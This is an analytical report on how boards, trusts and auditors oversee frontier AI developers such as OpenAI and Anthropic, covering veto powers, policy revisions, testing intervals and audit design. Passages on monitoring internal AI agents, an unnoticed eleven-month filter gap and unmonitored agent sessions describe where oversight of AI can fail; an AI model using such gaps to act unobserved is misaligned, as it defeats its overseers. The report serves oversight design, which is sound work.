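### The power to know and the power to stop

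Some boards see only the reports that executives choose to send, while others can demand documents and question staff. Both arrangements inform directors, but to overrule executives, directors also need the power to reverse a decision, replace the executives or refuse a change to the rules.

Directors who could stop a release may not hear about it in time. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The journalist Keach Hagey reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told directors in late 2022 that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one.

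Boeing's shareholders sued its directors on similar grounds after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. They alleged that the board had no committee responsible for safety and no routine for managers to report on it. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed the main claims to proceed, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle. OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are also Delaware corporations, so their directors have the same duty to set up some way of learning about their company's gravest risks.

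Even a well-informed board can fail to enforce its decision. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure and Altman returned four days after his dismissal, while most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The board had the legal right to replace Altman, but it could not keep the company together without him. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety.

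Some oversight committees in medicine have little formal power but great influence. In a large drug trial, an independent committee monitors the results while the company running the trial cannot see which treatment is doing better. In December 2006, one such committee told Pfizer that 82 patients taking its heart drug torcetrapib had died, against 51 in the comparison group. The committee could only recommend stopping, but Pfizer ended the trial of about 15,000 people at once. The committee had seen the raw results before Pfizer did and had agreed in advance how large a difference in deaths would be alarming. Directors at AI companies, by contrast, usually see evidence that the company's own staff have selected and interpreted.

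### OpenAI's safety committee and its Irish board

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. He left that September, when the company made the committee independent under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Executives brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26 per cent of the commercial company and can appoint or remove all of that company's directors.

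The committee's strongest power comes from a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025, while restructuring its business. According to Stokel-Walker, the committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Because OpenAI made this commitment to the attorney general, it cannot withdraw it just by editing a company policy.

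The committee's independence is harder to judge. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, serve only on the foundation's board, though Christiano attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer.

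OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's models in the European Union, has its own board. Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, these directors "exercise systemic risk oversight" for EU purposes. OpenAI does not list any powers for this role, such as a right to demand test results or to keep a model off the European market. The directors have a reason to ask questions because the subsidiary is responsible for complying with the EU's Code of Practice. But a parent company can ordinarily replace the directors of a subsidiary it owns, so they would have little power to refuse a release that headquarters wanted.

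### Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove four of the company's seven directors. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, holds one board seat, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs the board. Anthropic designed the trust so that its trustees have no financial interest in the company. They include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

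The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that they serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and that one of the five positions was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Self-selection protects the trust from investors, but a complacent group could keep appointing people like themselves. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

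Published accounts differ on how far the trust can intervene. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in the Swiss business magazine Bilanz, says the trust can stop company decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the company's stock market filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Anthropic's safety policy partly reconciles these accounts. The trustees ordinarily advise the company and choose the directors, but the policy requires their consent in one situation.

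Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve its Risk Reports without anyone else's consent. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires both the board and the trust to explicitly approve a report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on what Anthropic calls marginal risk, the argument that its models add relatively little to dangers that other companies' models create anyway. Either body can therefore block such a report.

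A veto makes sense here, because a company under pressure could use the marginal risk argument to excuse almost anything. However, Anthropic's own staff write the report, and if they conclude that the risk is low in absolute terms, they do not need the argument and the extra approvals do not apply. The Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people the veto is meant to check, decides how the policy applies and so settles any dispute over how heavily a report relies on the argument. The veto also exists only in a company policy, which the board can amend after consulting the trust, whereas the trust's right to elect directors is in the corporate charter.

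In April 2026, version 3.2 of the policy entitled the trust to regular briefings, let it request an outside review of any Risk Report, and required its approval of the reviewers. Before that, Anthropic had to commission a review only if a report covered a model able to automate AI research and omitted information that readers needed to assess the risk. Reviewers may receive the report up to a week after the board and the trust do, and have 30 days to comment. The policy does not require the company to hold back a model while it waits for their comments.

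### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company remains a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. They can therefore defend a costly delay as part of their job.

The listing changed who elects the directors whom the trust does not choose. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, ordinary shareholders previously elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and a class of investors elected a third director. Now all three seats depend on a general shareholder vote. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), 50.1 per cent of that vote belongs to a single share, owned by a company that the seven co-founders control. The founders therefore gained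 control of the seat that the investors used to fill.

The trust kept its four seats, a majority of the board, although one carries an additional approval requirement. According to loops, one of the four was vacant in early October, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive able to break a tie. During that vacancy, the trust's directors could not have outvoted Amodei's side on a release.

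In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company's founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees other than the founders receive a special class of share that carries votes on a few matters. In 2023, OpenAI's staff forced the board to back down by threatening to leave. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's founders and staff could defeat the trustees by voting, without such a threat. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

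Outside shareholders can do little if the trust neglects its duties. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) points out that an investor or group can go to court to enforce the trust agreement only if it has held at least 10 per cent of the relevant voting power for a year and keeps at least that much throughout the case. Amazon and Google each own more than 13 per cent of the company, but their stock has no vote on general matters. The founders, the company and the trustees have separate rights to enforce the agreement, so the task falls mainly to insiders.

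The listing also made a delay more visible to investors, who can sell as soon as a launch slips. Sharma, who advises international bodies on AI risk, suggests that before approving any launch, a board should ask its finance chief to model a 90-day delay, including the computing bills and customer obligations that would continue. If a board learns only during a crisis that it cannot afford to wait, it has in practice lost its power to stop a launch. Sharma also wants anyone who overrides a pause to record the reasons before the release.

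### Who may change the rules

A company can avoid breaking a safety rule by changing it first. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the trust. The same two people decide whether a model meets the policy. They can propose a weaker policy, but they cannot adopt it without the board's approval. The trustees cannot veto the change, though they could later replace directors who voted for it.

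At OpenAI, several senior staff and the Safety Advisory Group can propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, and the legal department runs the process. The company presents material changes to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight", but does not specify whether either may reject them. It promises to publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days, the deadline in California's SB 53, so outsiders could learn of a weaker rule after the company has begun to use it. Anthropic promises to publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect.

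Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, published on 24 February 2026, became the most disputed of these changes. Earlier versions committed the company not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The new version separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what others do from a more demanding set that it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone.

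The company defended this as a response to a collective action problem, in which no participant can achieve alone what all of them could achieve together. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful developer could then no longer do safety research on the most capable models, and the world could end up less safe.

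Anthropic (2026) also argued that its thresholds had proved less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but they did not show that it was high either. Slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared. Governments had not stepped in as the company had hoped, and some of the strongest protections were more than any single company could provide. A RAND report it cited described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it said this would have betrayed the policy's purpose.

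Critics called the change a broken promise. A commitment to pause is valuable only if the company keeps it when pausing is difficult, and Anthropic withdrew this one before facing that situation. The policy acknowledges that the situation it warns of, in which a careful developer stops and reckless ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen". Every competitor can also make the same collective action argument, and if each company refuses to stop until the others do, none of them will stop.

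Anthropic kept some narrower commitments. It will delay a model that could automate AI research if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay such a model if all its close competitors have strong protections and its own are worse. The company admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition applies. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause at any time, but that freedom gives nobody grounds to complain if the company carries on. Eight months later, Mowshowitz read the stock market filing and found that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators inside the company but would adopt the rest of its proposals for slowing AI development only if the whole industry did.

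The best reply to the critics is that Anthropic changed its promise openly. It published its reasons, admitted which of its original hopes had failed and kept the old versions online for comparison. Its log of changes, Anthropic (2026), also includes an October 2024 disclosure that the company had finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. Sceptics may suspect that it relaxed the rule because it was inconvenient, but the company has published the facts they need to make that case.

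In May 2025, Anthropic first applied its next level of security to a model and, the same month, excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that level had to withstand. The timing looks convenient. Anthropic published its reasoning, so security specialists can dispute it. It said the main danger came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal the model hardly changed the risk.

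Outsiders find it much harder to assess a change that a company does not mention. After OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, noticed that the company had narrowed its commitment to test fine-tuned versions of its models, which are given further training for particular uses. OpenAI's list of changes left this one out, so readers could find it only by comparing the two documents line by line, and even then they had no explanation from OpenAI to assess.

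### Whether anyone has used these powers

None of OpenAI's safety committee, its Irish board, Anthropic's board or the trust is publicly known to have blocked or delayed a release. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April 2026, and OpenAI paused some training that August. Each company presented the decision as its own, so it is unclear whether directors or trustees had pressed for it.

The lack of a known veto is weak evidence that these bodies are ineffective. Executives who expect a refusal may fix a problem before they ask for approval, or never propose the release. A body that approves everything would leave the same public record. To tell an effective body from one that approves everything, an outsider would need to know how often it had asked for more tests, attached conditions or sent a proposal back.

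Aprill told Stokel-Walker that outsiders struggle to judge a company's governance because it has to publish so little. Anthropic disclosed some of its arrangements when it filed for its listing, including the trust agreement, which had been private. But Frazier found nothing in the prospectus that explicitly required executives to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

Anthropic's Risk Reports give a partial view of its decisions to use certain powerful models internally. In them, the company must explain how it made such decisions between reports and whether they still look reasonable. At least 200 employees see the full text, so many people inside the company could challenge a misleading account. The board receives quarterly updates on alleged breaches of the policy. If an investigation confirms a breach that creates a material safety risk, Anthropic promises to notify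 the board promptly, but says only that it "may" tell the public.

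## How often models and safety programmes are checked

Executives and directors approve a model on the evidence they have at the time. That evidence becomes outdated as users find new ways around the filters, engineers connect the model to new tools, and the company trains stronger models that its rules may not suit. A developer therefore has to keep checking its models, its framework and its organisation, each on a separate schedule.

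A company could faithfully carry out any one of three checks, re-testing its models, reviewing its safety framework or auditing its organisation, and still miss problems that the other two would find. Suppose the framework requires staff to test every model's ability to break into computer networks. Re-testing might show that a model with a new tool can now enter a network it could not enter six months ago. A review of the framework might show that the test has become so easy that it no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones. An audit of the organisation might show that staff skipped the test for two models.

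### The intervals in force

| Source of the rule | Models | Framework | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months; extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | No fixed interval | Outside review of procedure about once a year |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Decision every 6 months on whether to update the reports on its most capable models | At least every 12 months | No separate audit interval |
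| California's SB 53 | Report with each new or substantially modified model; summaries of internal-use assessments every 3 months by default | At least once a year | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Updated report at least every 6 months for the most capable models, with exceptions | At least every 12 months | Company checks its own compliance during the framework assessment |

The information in a Risk Report can be older than the interval suggests. Anthropic may choose a coverage date up to 30 days before publication, and the report describes its models as of that date. If the next report comes six months later, readers may by then be relying on information that is seven months old. For a risky internal model, the 30 days start only when the company determines that the model goes significantly beyond the risks it has already analysed in public, so the company gets more time if it is slow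 to reach that conclusion.

OpenAI promises to decide every six months whether an update is needed, whereas the EU's Code requires an updated report unless an exception applies. OpenAI will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code's rules for comparing models. The exception for a planned release is the weakest, because a launch can be delayed while customers keep using the old model. The Code is also stricter about what counts as no change, since its test covers the model's tendencies and access to tools as well as its capabilities.

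SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer informs the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. The Act sets no interval for the assessments, so a developer that made none in a quarter would have nothing to summarise.

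Audits of the whole organisation are the least frequent checks. Anthropic's yearly outside review covers whether the company followed the main procedures in its policy, but explicitly excludes the quality of the results. Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring yearly independent audits.

### What sets off a check

When a company tests its models on a fixed schedule, outsiders can see when it is late. But a company that tests every January and July may change a model greatly in February and not have to test it again for five months. If nothing changes, staff spend weeks repeating tests whose results they already know.

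Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required staff to test a model again whenever its effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for algorithmic improvements that get more out of the same hardware. Unlike a fixed schedule, the compute trigger requires more frequent tests when development speeds up. In an example in its current policy, Anthropic assumes that computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes between seven and eight months. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year, and the trigger would require a test about every four months.

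A compute trigger misses improvements that need little or no extra training. A model may become more dangerous because someone writes better instructions for it, gives it a web browser or lets it work on a problem for longer. The three-month test was meant to catch such gains. The current policy has no numerical compute trigger. Instead, Anthropic publishes an extra analysis when it judges a newly released model to be "significantly more capable" than those it has analysed before.

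A capability trigger responds to what a model can do, which is more closely tied to the danger than the amount of computing that went into it. But someone has to measure the capability and decide whether it has reached the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard this can be. A model reaches it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A doubling in the pace of AI progress also counts if automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic has rewritten this definition twice since February 2026 and acknowledges that the threshold has been difficult to apply.

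In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the part of the threshold on the pace of progress (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI models, thinks the company had already met it. Crossing the threshold can make an outside review compulsory, but only once Anthropic itself concludes that it has crossed it.

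Public release is another common trigger for checks, but it leaves out models that a company uses only internally. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had paused general releases of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). If a rule required tests only at release, such a pause would also suspend the tests, even though employees might be using stronger models every month. Anthropic's deadline for risky internal models and California's summaries both address this. METR took another approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), assessing the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month, whether or not the companies released a model.

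Event triggers prompt a check after a particular change or failure. OpenAI will reassess a model if, for example, further training materially changes its abilities, a new use materially increases the risk, or a serious incident occurs. It may also run quicker tests when it releases an updated model. These triggers work only if somebody notices the event. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed that one of its filters had had a gap for eleven months, according to the security blog ai.rud.is (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Nobody had noticed the gap, so it could not have triggered a check.

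Frameworks also need triggers for review. OpenAI was still working out its safeguards standard for the Critical level when Astra's test results arrived. A yearly reminder might have helped, but a test score some way below Critical would have been a better trigger, because staff would have had to finish the standard before the models reached Critical.

### How much can change between checks

Suppose an engineer updates a filter and accidentally leaves one category of dangerous questions unscreened. The fault lasts until the company next checks its filters, which it does every T months. Since the fault is equally likely to arise at any point between checks, it lasts T/2 months on average and T months at most. With checks every six months, the average is three months.

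This assumes that every check finds the fault. If each check independently finds it with only probability p, the average wait becomes T × (1/p − 1/2) and there is no maximum. For six-monthly checks that each have a 50% chance of finding the fault, the average wait is nine months instead of three. Anthropic's eleven-month gap was almost twice the longest wait possible with reliable six-monthly checks.

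Models also improve between checks. If a measure of capability doubles every d days, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) over T days. METR publishes one such measure, the time horizon. To calculate it, METR gives a model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long human experts need for each. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time experts need, that it is expected to complete half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a task of that length faster than the two hours a person would need.

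METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that the time horizons of the best models had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The table applies all three doubling times to intervals of 6, 12 and 36 months.

| Interval | Average wait for a fault | Longest wait | Growth, d = 196 days | Growth, d = 131 days | Growth, d = 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
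| 6 months | 3 months | 6 months | 1.9 times | 2.6 times | 4.1 times |
| 12 months | 6 months | 12 months | 3.6 times | 6.9 times | 17 times |
| 36 months | 18 months | 36 months | 48 times | about 330 times | about 5,000 times |

METR estimated a task-completion time horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. If horizons doubled every 131 days, the best model would reach 14 hours six months later and 37 hours a year later. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, a warning it added to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026 along with a result for an early version of Mythos. A company that ran this test once a year could find that its models had exceeded the test's reliable range since the last check.

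The growth factors describe the best available models. A single released model does not double in ability every few months, so the factors matter most for a framework, which has to fit whatever the company builds next. The calculation also assumes that the doubling time stays constant and that software tasks are a reasonable guide to other abilities, such as help with biological weapons. A model with seven times the horizon does not pose seven times the risk. It may pose almost no extra risk until it can complete the last step of an attack, when the risk may rise sharply.

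The doubling time is uncertain. METR's range of 107 to 161 days for the period since 2023 implies that horizons grow by a factor of 5 to 11 a year. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks, since METR's previous set gave 165 days for the same period. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the completion times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Such errors are therefore a bigger problem for setting a threshold at a particular horizon than for estimating the speed of growth.

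Progress may since have accelerated. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as development moving around twice as fast as a year earlier. If time horizons also began to double twice as fast, a growth factor of 6.9 over a year would become about 48, because halving the doubling time squares the growth factor. The same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also becoming harder to measure.

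Organisations that face attacks from people using these models can also find that their risk analyses are out of date. In December 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". An AI model had broken into a hardened test network on every attempt. The agency now considers a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*. An organisation that reviews its cyber risks only every three years could rely on a 2025 analysis until 2028.

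### Anthropic's three-day overrun

Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that its evaluations had run three days over. It partly defended the overrun, explaining that staff had used the time to draw out more of the models' capabilities, which improved the tests. It also blamed an ambiguous definition of the three-month interval. The new version of the policy clarified the definition and measured its six-month interval by accumulated improvements made after a model's initial training.

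The three-day overrun hardly mattered, because capability with a doubling time of 131 days grows by less than 2 per cent in that time. The change to the rule mattered far more, because it allowed capability to grow by a factor of 2.6 between tests instead of 1.6. Anthropic defended the change by saying that rushing had made the tests worse.

Testing more often can make up for missing some faults. By the formula above, a test that is run every three months and finds two-thirds of faults leaves a fault in place for three months on average, as long as a perfect test run every six months. Anthropic's teams could therefore have missed a third of the problems in each quarterly round and still found them as quickly, on average, as with perfect six-monthly tests, provided that each round gave them a fresh chance to find what they had missed.

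But a badly designed test can miss the same problem every time. When Anthropic disclosed the overrun, it also admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it write out its reasoning before answering or counting the best of several attempts. Anthropic considered the risk from these omissions low. Still, if a model can design a dangerous experiment only when it reasons in writing, a tester who never lets it do so will underestimate it however often the test is repeated. This supports Anthropic's case for giving staff time to improve the tests.

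The company can run light automated tests often and save thorough studies for longer intervals, or for when a light test gives a worrying result. The EU's Code takes this approach, requiring lighter tests between full assessments at points that the company defines in advance, for instance by time, training compute or the number of people with access. METR's work suggests that a full assessment every month would be difficult. A single time horizon measurement typically takes at least one or two weeks, because staff must set up the model, rerun broken tests and check for cheating.

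Running a test more often does not help once models score near its maximum, because the score no longer distinguishes a model just above a threshold from one far beyond it. Anthropic's best tests of automated research had reached that point by August 2026, according to ai.rud.is. When this happens, staff need time to build harder tests, and repeating the old ones on a tight schedule would take up that time.

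### Older industries check more slowly

The American process safety rule for chemical plants requires employers to audit their compliance at least every three years. Management-system certificates, including those for ISO/IEC 42001, also run on a three-year cycle, but the certifying body must carry out a smaller surveillance audit at least once a year. Airlines on the safety register of the International Air Transport Association, their trade body, undergo an audit every two years. The World Association of Nuclear Operators sends a team of experts from other operators to review each plant about every four years, and the team usually returns about halfway between reviews to check on progress. The association reviewed plants about every six years before it shortened the interval after the Fukushima disaster in 2011.

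These long intervals apply to audits of organisations, so they do not justify a three-year gap between tests of an AI model. The chemical plant's employer must also certify every year that its operating procedures are current, and review its hazard analysis at least every five years. Most importantly, it must review any change to the equipment or process before making it, unless it is only replacing a part with an equivalent one. Engineers who want to run a reactor hotter, for example, need a review first. The three-yearly audit checks whether staff have been carrying out these reviews.

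For the same reason, a yearly audit of an AI company's organisation may be frequent enough if staff test models after every change, including new tools, altered filters and wider internal access as well as new training. The auditor can then sample the test records to find out whether anyone skipped a test. Without these records, the auditor can assess the models only as they are on the day of the visit.

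AI developers also change their procedures faster than chemical companies usually do. In 2026, for example, Anthropic had five versions of its policy by July. A yearly reviewer then has to establish which version applied to each decision, and some of the staff who made those decisions may have left. This is a reason for an extra audit after a major rewrite.

Outside reviews of models are also delayed. Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, describing its models as of 15 July. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared on 20 October, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. With a doubling time of 131 days, the best models' time horizons would have grown by a factor of about 1.8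 in those 113 days.

METR agreed that the July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. This conclusion would have been more useful in July, but publishing faster would only partly solve the delay because outside reviewers need time to do careful work. Anthropic could also give reviewers the draft report before its own executives decide, and it says it wants to work towards finishing outside reviews before the board and the trust receive the report.

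### Continuous monitoring

Some checks run continuously. Filters screen conversations as they happen, and automated systems look for suspicious behaviour by AI agents working inside the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes monitoring that reviews internal use afterwards and measures that block some actions. If an agent tries to copy a restricted file, automated monitoring may raise the alarm within minutes, whereas the next scheduled assessment might be months away.

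Monitoring shows what a model does but little about what it could do in other circumstances. A model may be able to help design a weapon even if no user has yet asked in the right way. To find that out before an attacker does, staff have to set up the dangerous situation deliberately in an evaluation. Monitoring is better than evaluation at finding uses that nobody thought to test for.

A continuous safeguard can also fail without anyone noticing, as Anthropic's filter did for eleven months. The company can detect such failures sooner by sending harmless imitations of dangerous requests through the filter and counting how many it catches. This takes little effort, so staff could do it every day and after each update. A fault would then go unnoticed for half a day on average, assuming the imitations covered the part of the filter that had failed. A scheduled assessment would still have to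 check that coverage.

Human evaluators can also work continuously. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed that the law provide for independent evaluators embedded in AI companies, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some. An embedded evaluator could question a change to a training run on the day staff make it, while an outside reviewer might first read about it in a report months later. Whether the public learns anything depends on how independent the evaluators are and what the company lets them publish.

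## Who carries out audits and when their findings can be trusted

Outside examiners, including those who work inside an AI company, may test a model, check whether staff followed the company's procedures, or judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Each assessment needs different evidence, and a company can do well on one and badly on another.

Outsiders have had the most practice at testing models. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved. METR thought Mythos 5 probably could not yet automate research projects lasting several weeks, but could not put an upper limit on its abilities without more hard tasks. An evaluator without enough hard tasks has to rely more on the company. For its September assessment of the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026)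 drew largely on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten working days.

Auditors check compliance more by reading records than by running tests. Suppose a developer's procedure requires four steps before a release: staff measure how often a filter blocks requests for help with a biological weapon, a committee reviews the figure, an executive signs a decision, and the company publishes a summary. The filter blocks 95 per cent of the requests. An auditor finds records of all four steps and reports that the company followed its procedure.

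A specialist judging the risk would also consider repeated attempts. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. Unless the company also suspends accounts after a few refusals, the filter barely slows a persistent attacker. The company therefore fails the judgement on risk despite passing the compliance check, because its procedure required staff to measure the filter but set no limit on what could get past it.

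### How internal audit would work

Internal auditors check a company's own controls and report to its board, so that the executives whose work they examine cannot suppress the results. Most large banks and listed companies have them. Frontier developers' safety frameworks rarely provide for internal audit, and seven of the 12 that SaferAI scored earned nothing for it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes what such a function would look like.

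A chief audit executive leads the internal audit team, which has a mandate to examine the company's governance, risk management and controls and, in principle, has unrestricted access to internal information. The auditors first list everything they could examine and rank it by risk. The chief audit executive then proposes a plan for the coming months, and the board approves it. An executive who wants to avoid an audit therefore has to persuade the board to drop it.

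Gomez and colleagues sort audits by what they cover. In a model audit, auditors examine the model's dangerous abilities and whether its filters work under attack. This gets closest to the source of the danger, but it needs scarce specialists, can hold up a release, and goes out of date quickly as people find new ways around safeguards. Auditors can also examine the systems around the model, such as access controls, activity logs and the protection of its weights. These systems change more slowly, and ordinary IT and security auditors already have many of the skills needed. Governance audits, which cover who may approve a release or override an objection, are the cheapest and stay valid longest. Auditing all three areas costs the most, but auditors can then notice, for example, when the board believes a safeguard works but engineers know it is broken.

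Suppose an auditor is checking the system that monitors AI agents at work inside a company. The policy requires monitoring of every agent, and the design documents and interviews with engineers all describe complete coverage. To test this, the auditor takes a random sample of 60 agent sessions from the computing cluster's records and looks for each one in the monitor's logs. If 5 per cent of all sessions are not monitored, the sample has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The sample has to come from the cluster's records because a list produced by the monitor would leave out the sessions it had missed.

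Suppose an auditor finds that four sessions are missing from the monitor's records. Under the professional standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors, a finding states the rule, what the auditor found, the cause and the possible effect. Here the cause might be that one research team starts its agents through a tool that nobody connected to the monitor. The company then agrees on a corrective action with a named owner and a deadline, and after the deadline the auditor draws a new sample to check whether it worked. Executives may instead decide to accept the gap. The standards require the chief audit executive to take the matter to the board if they think the gap exceeds the risk the company has said it will tolerate and they cannot resolve it with the executives.

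Barings' auditors recommended taking away one of Nick Leeson's two jobs, but managers didn't follow up and left him in both. An internal auditor also depends on the company for a salary and on the board for protection. Gomez and colleagues suggest a mixed team, with a chief audit executive on staff who brings in outside specialists. This limits how many outsiders see sensitive material while adding people whose careers don't depend on the company. A mixed team helps less when the company's founders dominate the board, because the auditor then reports to the people under audit.

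### A design for outside audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a system of outside audits. Auditors would use secure access to confidential information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with the law, its own policies and industry best practice. Several of the 40-odd contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies or might do so, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions. They know the practical problems well, and their employers would gain work if the proposal succeeded.

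The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to chatbots. They would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, decision-making and the models it uses only internally. An auditor who looked only at a released model could correctly report that it refuses dangerous requests, but miss that hundreds of employees had access to a version without those refusals.

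Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence readers should place in an audit's conclusions. At level 1, which they consider the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and assess risk across the organisation. At level 4, they could rule out any material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

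Auditors at different levels would check a claim such as "we did not train this model on the test questions" in different ways. A level 1 auditor might ask the company and check whether the answer is consistent with the model's scores. With level 2 access, the auditor might read training records and interview the engineers. To reach level 4, the auditor would have to establish that the records were complete and that no other training run had taken place, which would probably require a trustworthy way to account for the company's computing power.

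Auditors' access would depend on the level of the audit, and could extend to a model's internal workings, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Auditors would choose their own measures of safety, and the company could correct factual errors in a draft without influencing its conclusions. Auditors would list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when one of them stopped being true.

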